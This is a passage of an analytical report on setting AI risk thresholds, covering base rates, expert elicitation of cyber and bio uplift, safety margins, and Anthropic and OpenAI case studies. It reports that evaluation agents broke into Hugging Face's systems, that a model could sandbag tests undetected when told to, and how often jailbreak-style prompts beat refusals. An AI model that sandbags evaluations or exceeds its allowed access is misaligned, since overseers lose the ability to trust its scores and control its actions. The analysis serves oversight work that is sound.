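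Developers could copy a risk limit from another industry, but these limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances allow a probability of one in a million per year, whereas Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow only one in a hundred billion. Even the British limit is a thousand times stricter than the T of 0.001 used above. With two attempts a year, it would reduce the largest acceptable uplift from 1.5 to 1.0005, which no trial could distinguish from no uplift. A developer that adopted such a limit would have to rely almost entirely on its safeguards or on evidence that attempts are extremely rare.

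The scope of the limit also matters. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which hardly changed the total. If T covers all AI-enabled attacks, each developer and each type of attack can have only a share of it. The period matters too, because a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapons project that takes three years.

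Regulators often set two limits instead of one. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator usually has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. AI developers could also use two limits where their estimates are too rough to support a single one.

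### Base rates for rare events

To estimate N, p or π, a developer has to choose a reference class, meaning the past cases it considers similar enough to count. For rare events, this choice can affect the estimate more than any later calculation.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses a database of past plots. Of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 23, or about 26%, led to its use. For chemical plots, the figures were 214 of 387, or 55%, but only 11 of the 387 caused 100 or more casualties. Anterola and colleagues count only successful, sophisticated biological attacks and conclude that the modern base rate is effectively zero. The estimated chance that a biological plot succeeds is therefore either about one in four or close to zero, depending on the reference class. The broader class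 has more data, but most of its cases may be little like an attempt to start a pandemic.

Both figures also depend on which plots came to light. The 89 exclude plotters who gave up early without anyone noticing, so the success rate looks higher than it was. Even without this problem, 23 of 89 is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 36%.

The framework uses these historical shares as cutoffs. A likelihood of deployment of at least 26% for a biological weapon, or 55% for a chemical one, meets one of its criteria. This again confuses usual results with harmful ones, because the shares describe how past plots typically went, not how much risk is acceptable. A model could raise a novice's chance of deploying a biological weapon from 1% to 20% and still fall below the 26% cutoff.

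Cybercrime records are plentiful, but estimates of the losses still differ widely. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues instead use an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This estimate combines surveys of victims with spending on defence, and is 30 times the FBI figure. Victims don't report every crime to the FBI, so a developer that used only the FBI figure would greatly underestimate the baseline.

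The probability π that a new model is dangerous depends on the reference class used to estimate it. Only a tiny share of all released models could help cause a catastrophe, but the share is probably much higher among models that outscored every predecessor on a relevant test. Either class can be reasonable, but a developer that picks the second has already used the high score to choose π. If it then updates π with the likelihood ratio for the same score, it counts the evidence twice.

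When no reference class fits the whole event, analysts can divide it into stages and look for data on each. For example, many people have laboratory training, and some attackers have tried to cause mass deaths, though nobody has combined the two to start an epidemic.

### From a trial result to a death toll

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation, took this approach to connect a specific trial result with a specific risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His model has six inputs:

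- how many people there are at each level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people an epidemic would kill

Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

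His 90% intervals for the annual probability are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without this AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the analysis and made their own estimates. Their median was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to his. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had seen his figures and may have stayed near them.

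The limit on uplift is sensitive to the baseline, as Righetti's estimates show. If the tolerated increase is again 0.001 a year, his central estimate of 0.15% gives a largest acceptable uplift of 1.67. The low end of his range gives 6, and the high end gives 1.07. The AI in his scenario raises the annual probability about sevenfold, so it exceeds all three limits. A model that doubled the probability would be acceptable only under the low-end baseline.

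### Expert estimates of cyber risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that expert estimates may be necessary where historical data are sparse, but that researchers have barely studied their limits for frontier AI. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has gone furthest in testing them and has published the experts' individual answers as well as the averages.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help a criminal group create malware for an attack on a large company. The experts were told that professional forecasters put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. They then considered five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, that had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and five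 and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI could solve. They had 15 minutes per task to write down an estimate, discuss it in one of two discussion groups, and give a final estimate.

Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what was being asked. On a puzzle that had taken the fastest team about four hours, the three remaining experts in one group answered 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the other both answered 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve the puzzle would help them a lot. The second thought that solving isolated puzzles is little evidence of how much an AI would help with real malware, which involves many connected problems. With a limit of 1.5 on uplift, safeguards would be needed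 under the first group's answers but not the second's.

A larger panel would give a more precise average, but it wouldn't show which group was right. Settling that would take evidence, for example from an uplift trial, on whether people who have a puzzle-solving model write better malware. The question has become more pressing because Anterola and colleagues report that models now solve about 93% of Cybench, and the experts expected a model that could solve all of it to raise the chance of success to between 40% and 65%.

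SaferAI's later study covers nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each type, Murray, Quarks and colleagues estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. The nine worked on only one type, ransomware attacks on small companies, because even that required about 50 estimates from each expert. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. After an online discussion, the experts gave all their estimates again.

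A computer then combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each input from that expert's range, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. The resulting distribution of possible annual losses preserves the disagreement between experts. The experts agreed more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates of these quantities spread further apart as the AI became more capable. One expert estimated that one value would be a third as large with AI as without it, which may have been a mistake.

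For the other eight types of attack, the researchers used five simulated experts, each of them the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 given a different description of the expert's background. On ransomware, where they could compare simulated and human experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the inputs compounds these differences, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as high. The results for the other eight attacks may therefore be much too low.

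Two of those results are also odd, because they imply that the AI of late 2025 made espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies less harmful. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated experts who predicted that AI would hinder attackers, and partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of huge losses. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

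Larger panels are possible when the questions are broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds, and asked how severe various harms would be over five years. Two years in a relevant job was enough to qualify. Such a survey can help rank risks, but it doesn't connect them to a test score, so it can't show where a cutoff should be.

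### How the parts of a model fit together

Most of these models multiply the chances of completing each stage of an attack. This is correct only if each chance is conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier stages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each stage 90% of the time, while the others complete each stage 10% of the time. The average for every stage is 50%. Multiplying five of these averages gives a 3% chance of completing all five stages, but the true figure is about 30%, because most attackers who get past the first stage are skilled. SaferAI therefore asked its experts to assume success at the previous stage.

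A Bayesian network represents such connections in a diagram. Each node is an uncertain quantity, such as an attacker's skill or the success of one stage, and arrows show which quantities directly affect others. The analyst gives each node a set of probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. After new evidence about one node, such as a benchmark result, the analyst uses Bayes' theorem to update the rest. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using these networks to set cyber thresholds. They illustrate this with phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, but don't arrive at a specific threshold. The network makes assumptions visible and easy to revise, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities, and two groups of experts in the pilot gave widely different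 estimates for the same one.

Using probabilities they chose themselves, Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in total expected harm from cyberattacks. Safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to bring this below $1 billion, the threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. That threshold applies to a single incident, so Anterola and colleagues treat it only as a rough guide for annual harm.

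The estimate scales with the assumed global losses. If these were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the added harm would be about $14 billion. Using the FBI's reported losses as the baseline would still give over $2 billion. The conclusion that public access exceeds the limit holds under all three baselines. Whether access for vetted customers would be acceptable depends on which baseline is right and on how well the vetting works, which nobody has publicly measured.

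Their proposed cutoff, however, doesn't use the dollar estimate. Safeguards would apply once a model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least once. No model had done so before 2026, but in April of that year GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. They chose this cutoff because it marks a visible change in ability and is harder to dispute than a particular success rate. The harm model only helps explain why that change matters.

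Researchers modeling the risk of biological attacks have no record of outcomes to check their model against, and they found that they couldn't set a cutoff. They can say only that a cutoff would need expert estimates showing that AI raises the chance of success at the stages that now hold attackers back. Help with planning wouldn't count, because current AI models already provide plenty of it and attackers would still fail at later stages. No such estimates exist yet for the full sequence of stages.

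### False precision

Critics can fairly object that these models produce numbers far more exact than the knowledge behind them. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) reports that a modified version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was associated with 568.17 expected casualties a year from the nerve agent sarin. No one could know such a figure to two decimal places, and even the first digit is probably wrong.

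Rounding wouldn't fully answer the objection. Righetti cites two analysts of nuclear terrorism who used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions, and such events are so rare that experience may never show who was closer. A company could also choose inputs that favor releasing its AI model and present the result as science. Koessler and colleagues warn that the calculation would add a "veneer of plausibility".

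A threshold stated in words still depends on how often attacks succeed without AI and how much additional risk is acceptable. Suppose a policy requires safeguards for "significant" uplift, and the developer decides that an uplift of 1.4, or 40% more successful attacks, isn't significant. If attackers succeed once every 100 years without AI, the developer has accepted an additional success every 250 years. If it would never knowingly accept more than one additional success per thousand years, it must believe that unaided attackers succeed no more than once every 400 years. The policy doesn't include the assumed success rate or the acceptable increase. Adding one number to a threshold may not help much if other terms remain vague. A passage from the AI company Magic, reproduced by Jackson and colleagues, refers to a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks, but also to a "substantial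 chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

Quantitative predictions are also easier to prove wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and annual losses hardly change, reviewers can see that something is wrong with the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This argument works better for cybercrime, where there are losses to count, than for biological attacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that a quantitative model can show which inputs cause most of the uncertainty and disagreement, even before any harm occurs.

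A rough estimate can be good enough for a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year in his scenario at about $100 billion. Safeguards that cost $100 million a year would pay for themselves by preventing 12 of those deaths. His range for expected deaths with this AI is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, but even if the AI added only 1,000, the safeguards would break even by preventing just over 1% of them. A developer who was sure that a model had reached this level wouldn't need a better estimate to justify the expense. With a less capable model, the added deaths might number anywhere from 2 to 500. The same safeguards could then be a waste of money or well worth it, and the developer would have to narrow the range before deciding.

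## Measurement error and safety margins

The same model can score differently if testers change the tasks, the tools or the number of attempts, so a result just below a cutoff doesn't prove that the model's ability is below it. A safety margin is the distance between the result that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. Its size should depend on how wrong the result could be. AI developers mostly don't know this for their evaluations, unlike laboratories, which know it fairly precisely for blood tests.

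### Repeat tests and grey zones in medicine

If a nurse takes blood from the same person on ten mornings, the laboratory will report ten slightly different glucose levels. Some of the difference is analytical variation, which comes from the instrument and would appear even if staff measured one sample ten times. The rest is mostly biological variation, because a person's glucose moves around its usual level. Laboratories express each as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, and combine them like this:

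total CV = √(CV_analytical² + CV_biological²)

For fasting glucose, biological variation is about 5%. If analytical variation is 2%, the total is 5.4%. A person whose usual level is 120 milligrams per decilitre, below the diabetes limit of 126, would then get a result at or above the limit about 18% of the time. This is one reason doctors normally want two abnormal results before they diagnose diabetes in someone without symptoms. Requiring a second abnormal result cuts this person's risk of a false diagnosis to about 3%. It also misses more true cases, since someone whose usual level is 132 would get two results above the limit only 64% of the time.

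To judge whether a change between two results is real, laboratories use the reference change value:

RCV = √2 × Z × √(CV_analytical² + CV_biological²)

The √2 allows for variation in both results, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For glucose the formula gives about 15%, so a rise from 120 to 130 could easily be chance, but a rise to 140 probably isn't.

Precision matters most near the limit. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and cardiologists treat a level above the 99th percentile of a healthy population as a sign of injury. Expert guidelines therefore recommend an analytical coefficient of variation (CV) of at most 10% at that concentration. Under these guidelines, a test with a CV of 10% to 20% there is still usable, but one above 20% is unacceptable. If a test has a 99th percentile of 14 nanograms per litre, as one common test does, and a CV of 10%, then 95%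 of repeat measurements of a sample at the limit would fall between about 11 and 17.

Emergency doctors who suspect a heart attack don't rely on that limit alone. In the European Society of Cardiology's rapid procedure for the same test, a first result below 5 rules out a heart attack if the pain began more than three hours earlier, and a result of 52 or above makes one likely. Most other patients have a second test an hour later. If the first result was below 12 and the second differs from it by less than 3, a heart attack is also ruled out, while a difference of 5 or more suggests one. Patients who still fit neither group stay under observation. No single cutoff could both miss almost no heart attacks and avoid false alarms, so the procedure uses a low one for the first purpose and a high one for the second.

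Anthropic's two cutoffs for the Claude Opus 4 uplift trial, 2.8 and 5 times, had a grey zone between them, as some hospital tests do. A hospital can retest a patient within an hour, but a new uplift trial can take months.

### Sampling error and a clear pass

Suppose a developer sets an indicator cutoff at 60%, and a model solves 25 of 50 tasks. The tasks are only a sample of those the developer could have written, so the model's true success rate may be higher than its 50% score. If its true rate were 60%, it would still solve 25 or fewer about one time in ten. The one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest true rate consistent with the result at that confidence level, is about 62%. Because this bound is above the cutoff, sampling error alone is enough to prevent a clear pass.

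A larger test with the same score would settle this:

| Tasks | Solved | Upper bound on the true rate | Highest score that would clear a 60% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 62% | 46% |
| 200 | 100 | 56% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 53% | 57% |

The margin needed shrinks from 14 points to 3 in the last column. Around 80 tasks would have been enough for a model that solves exactly half.

Many real evaluations are no larger than the one in this example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models look for 41 real bugs in the company's own research experiments. Astra found 32 of them (78%), below the indicator cutoff for High capability in AI self-improvement. The upper bound for that result is about 88%, so it would not have been clearly below a cutoff of 85%, for example.

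The calculation also assumes the tasks are independent. OpenAI's test of laboratory troubleshooting has 156 questions, but they come from 52 experimental protocols with three questions each. A model that understands a protocol will probably do well on all three. If the correlation within each protocol is 0.5, the 156 questions carry as much information as 156/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 78 independent ones.

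The cutoff can be imprecise too. For the troubleshooting test, OpenAI used the 80th percentile of 12 experts with doctorates, which is close to the third-best score among them. A different 12 experts might have produced quite a different cutoff. Neither problem mattered for Astra, which scored 48% against a cutoff of 36%. Adjusting for questions it refused to answer raised its score to 63%, and adding more questions to the test would not have revealed that 15-point difference.

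### Errors that more tasks cannot reduce

A test with thousands of tasks gives a precise estimate of how the model performs under the test's conditions. If those conditions limit the model's performance, adding tasks only makes the developer more confident in an estimate that is too low. For example, if a model's true success rate is 50% under test conditions but 65% with better tools, a larger test would still put it below a 60% cutoff that it can exceed.

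Incomplete elicitation is the best-documented error of this type. A model that solves a task in one of five attempts scores 20% on a single try but has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An attacker who can recognise success will keep trying. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy, still included in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It believed there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

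The safety margin needed for elicitation depends on how much better others might do than the developer. Google expects that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting some dangerous capabilities than its own testers do, so it says its evaluations have to be conservative. It makes an exception for automated AI research because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into eliciting that capability than Google does, and because it can observe how much its models speed up its own staff.

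Differences between a test and the real task can distort results in either direction. On ExploitBench, where Astra had a perfect score, models get the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. A real attacker looking for unknown flaws has much less information. Astra also seems to have remembered some old flaws from its training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024 and succeeded with that. OpenAI thinks such memories may have inflated the score. A test can also understate a real danger, for instance if it forbids the model from asking a person for help at the one step it can't do alone.

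Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to cover with a margin, because a model that can lower its own score can lower it by any amount. OpenAI says that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers instructed it to, but has not reported that it does so unprompted in ordinary tests. OpenAI's policy lists two possible responses: finding a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging, or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. The model's performance on related tasks could give testers clues to that bound. For example, expert repair of ordinary software combined with failure on simple security problems would be reason to suspect sandbagging.

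Finally, the ability may grow before anyone tests it again. The scores of OpenAI's successive models show how uneven this growth can be:

| Test in the Astra system card | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 15% | 38% |
| Escaping or exploiting software like OpenAI's internal systems (22 challenges) | 5% | 45% |
| Analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 69% | 99% |
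| Predicting how mutations change a human protein (maximum 1) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.43 | 0.45 |

A margin of 10 points would have been far too small to give warning of the next model's cyber skills. On the two biology tests, where the cutoffs for Critical capability are 0.60 and 0.75, neither score was close to its cutoff, and on one test the remaining distance was several times larger than the latest improvement. Developers who use the same margin everywhere will set it too large in some areas or too small in others.

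### Margins in published policies

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined its safety margin in terms of effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for better methods. The policy required Anthropic to set cutoffs that a model would reach with one-sixth of the effective compute a dangerous model would need. It also required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. A model just below the cutoff could therefore increase fourfold in effective compute before the next test, which left a factor of 1.5 for other errors.

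To use this buffer, testers have to convert it from compute into test points. Suppose the danger starts at 80% on some test. If each doubling of effective compute adds 10 points, a sixfold increase adds 26 points, so the cutoff should be 54%. If each doubling adds only 5 points, the cutoff should be 67%. Testers would have to know this rate for a model nobody has trained yet, and an ability that appears suddenly has no steady rate.

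Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and called for informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next round of tests. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improve fairly smoothly with scale, but wrote that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

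The same revision doubled the testing interval to six months, after one round of evaluations had finished three days late. Anthropic sensibly wanted to avoid rushed elicitation, but a longer interval allows more progress between tests. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, it would grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six.

OpenAI's policy has no numerical margin either. Because the company treats test results as a lower bound, it allows for uncertainty in its overall judgement, but outsiders can't tell how large that allowance is.

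Google's alert thresholds include a safety buffer to allow for progress between assessments. If its models improve faster than expected, Google can test more often or adjust the thresholds. The 2026 version doesn't specify the buffer's size. Google can also update a threshold that a model has already reached, which is one way for thresholds to drift.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025, makes a safety margin compulsory for the companies that sign it. They must apply one whenever they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and has to allow for three sources of uncertainty:

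- changes in the danger itself, such as abilities that improve after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as incomplete elicitation or a poor record of similar assessments
- safeguards that turn out to be less effective than expected, for example because users get around them

The Code doesn't prescribe a margin size, but its reference to the record of similar assessments suggests a practical way to choose one. A developer could retest models it tested a year ago, using today's tools, and see how far the old scores fell short. If the typical shortfall was 12 points and the worst was 25, a margin of 5 would be hard to defend. Retesting would replace part of the guess about elicitation with data, though it would not reveal sandbagging. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit the Code and California's law in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework.

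### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

A policy can also set a default for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. A model that reached this threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which consist of a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having reached it.

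Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22 under this rule. It said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. The evidence included the uplift trial, in which Opus 4 came close to the lower cutoff. Anthropic described the new protections as precautionary and said it might remove or adjust them if further work showed that the model was below the threshold.

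For deployment, Anthropic added classifiers that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. For security, it reported more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the servers. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers its security standard covered. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insiders compromised by a state.

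The precaution was easier to take because the classifiers targeted a small set of topics, so most users would hardly notice them. It also helped that Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards seven months earlier and was able to put them in place for the release. A company that has no safeguards prepared when it discovers it can't rule out danger has a much harder choice between delaying the release and breaking its own rules.

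Anthropic has since had the same difficulty with another threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it released Opus 4.5, it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. That commitment depends on comparing models, which is easier than determining whether a model has reached the threshold.

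### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's policy has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model meets the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks.

A model is Critical if, with tools, it can find flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about (zero-days) and write working exploits for them. It must do this at all levels of severity and "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

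A High model needs safeguards and security that meet a standard described in the policy. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 policy did not contain that standard, and OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

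There turned out to be little time to do so. Coulton (2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Six months later, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, on August 6, from expert assessments and a few days of test results.

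OpenAI was already dealing with a security failure in which agents running a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded to the break-in by pausing certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve its safeguards. The finding about Astra's abilities did not prompt the pause.

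After the finding, OpenAI paused less secure work on Astra and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold as of August 18, as was the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It also reports that monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI again resolved doubt in favour of caution, as staff were expected to pause any activity that set off a high-priority alarm unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

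On August 28, the company restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, 25 days after saying it could not rule this out.

The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's protections. The experts realised that the tested version lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in less than 12 hours.

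The security company Irregular, an outside tester, also saw Astra find previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. A developer who wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that two targets in OpenAI's own laboratory are not "many", and that Irregular's results showed the model falling short. OpenAI adopted the more cautious reading, although the other would have been difficult to defend for long given such strong results on well-protected products.

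It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule. It did not stop all development of Astra, and it restarted a large run before it announced the final finding. But the rule applies only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI says it set higher safety and security requirements before the restart. Outsiders could not check those requirements against the published policy, which had no Critical standard. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices.

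OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber features at first. For everyone else, OpenAI relied on refusals, classifiers and monitoring. In its tests with prompts designed to defeat refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

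Safeguards need a margin as well, because their average success rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. However, the attacker would still face the other layers, and OpenAI chose these prompts because they were difficult.

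### Warning levels between thresholds

In 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. It added protections related to both. As with Opus 4, Anthropic decided on safeguards in the uncertain area below a threshold, and no published cutoff determined when the protections for novel weapons should start.

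One proposed remedy is to keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add intermediate warning levels below them. The argument for this starts from the fact that showing a model is dangerous takes more evidence than concluding it isn't. A developer can conclude that a model can't help someone make a novel weapon by pointing to a single step where its help is missing or unproven, but showing that it can would require evidence about nearly the whole process, which would be unethical to test from start to finish. Partial evidence of danger can therefore always look insufficient, even if everyone assesses it honestly.

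A warning level would instead refer to a particular obstacle and something testers can measure. For example, a developer might commit to stronger protections if a model halves the time trained biologists need for a difficult design task, or if experts have to correct fewer than one in ten of the model's steps. The developer would choose these numbers before seeing the results, and outsiders could check whether it kept its promise.

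The imbalance also depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, the company had to show that the model was below the threshold, so missing evidence counted in favour of safeguards. A developer could keep that rule without adding warning levels. But capable models might almost never pass, and the threshold would then no longer help the developer decide which models need more protection. Warning levels could still distinguish between those models.

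They would also bring more false alarms. If a policy had five independent triggers and each had a 5% chance of going off for a harmless model, at least one would go off 23% of the time. This is acceptable if the first response is minor, such as further tests or closer monitoring, but not if every trigger delays a release. A trigger can also measure the wrong obstacle. For example, halving the time for design work matters little if attackers fail later because they can't grow the organism.

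Some policies already include warning levels. In April 2026, Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks below its main thresholds and call for proportionate safeguards. OpenAI's High level, which comes before Critical, gave the company six months' notice in cybersecurity, but the policy did not require it to write the Critical standard once a model had reached High. A warning level needs a deadline for preparing the next set of safeguards, or the developer may reach the next threshold without them.

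## Expert judgement and staff surveys

An AI model that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, because its successors would be developed faster, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have a threshold for this capability. Tests have lately been of little help in applying these thresholds, because the newest models get close to full marks on most research tasks that a developer can set and grade. Anthropic has had to rely mostly on the judgement of its own staff and, more recently, of an outside evaluator.

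### Tests that ran out

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. A second set contained scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Its designer chose a threshold of 0.6 by judgement, and a score below that would have counted as evidence that the model was not at entry level. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence that the model was still below the level of a new researcher. On a third test, the model solved an average of only about 21 of 45 hard software problems, though fixing software is one part of research.

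Anthropic also tracked its models' progress over time by estimating how much more computation the previous model would have needed to match each new one. In February it estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, later found that progress at Anthropic had been faster since October 2025. Few new models had appeared between October and February, so a change in the trend would have been hard to see in February.

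### How much acceleration counts

The three companies define dramatic acceleration differently.

| Threshold | Required speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | 2 times | The rate expected without much help from AI, and also the fastest sustained rate seen without it, over at least three model generations |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5 times, for several months | The company's progress in 2024 |
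| Google | "Substantial" | Historical rates |

OpenAI's Critical level requires a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for which OpenAI gives the example of four weeks. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's definition if AI was the main cause, and perhaps Google's, but would be far from meeting OpenAI's.

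OpenAI's baseline is fixed, while Google's could change as years of accelerated progress become part of the historical record. Anthropic's depends on a judgement about when AI began to contribute significantly. If Anthropic decided that AI's contribution in 2025 was still minor, fast progress that year would raise the baseline and make the threshold harder to reach.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second criterion for the threshold that doesn't require measuring progress. An AI agent meets OpenAI's criterion if it outperforms human research scientists. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

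### Four versions of one threshold

Anthropic first included AI research among its thresholds in October 2024. In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, it split the threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the entry-level threshold and described dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one.

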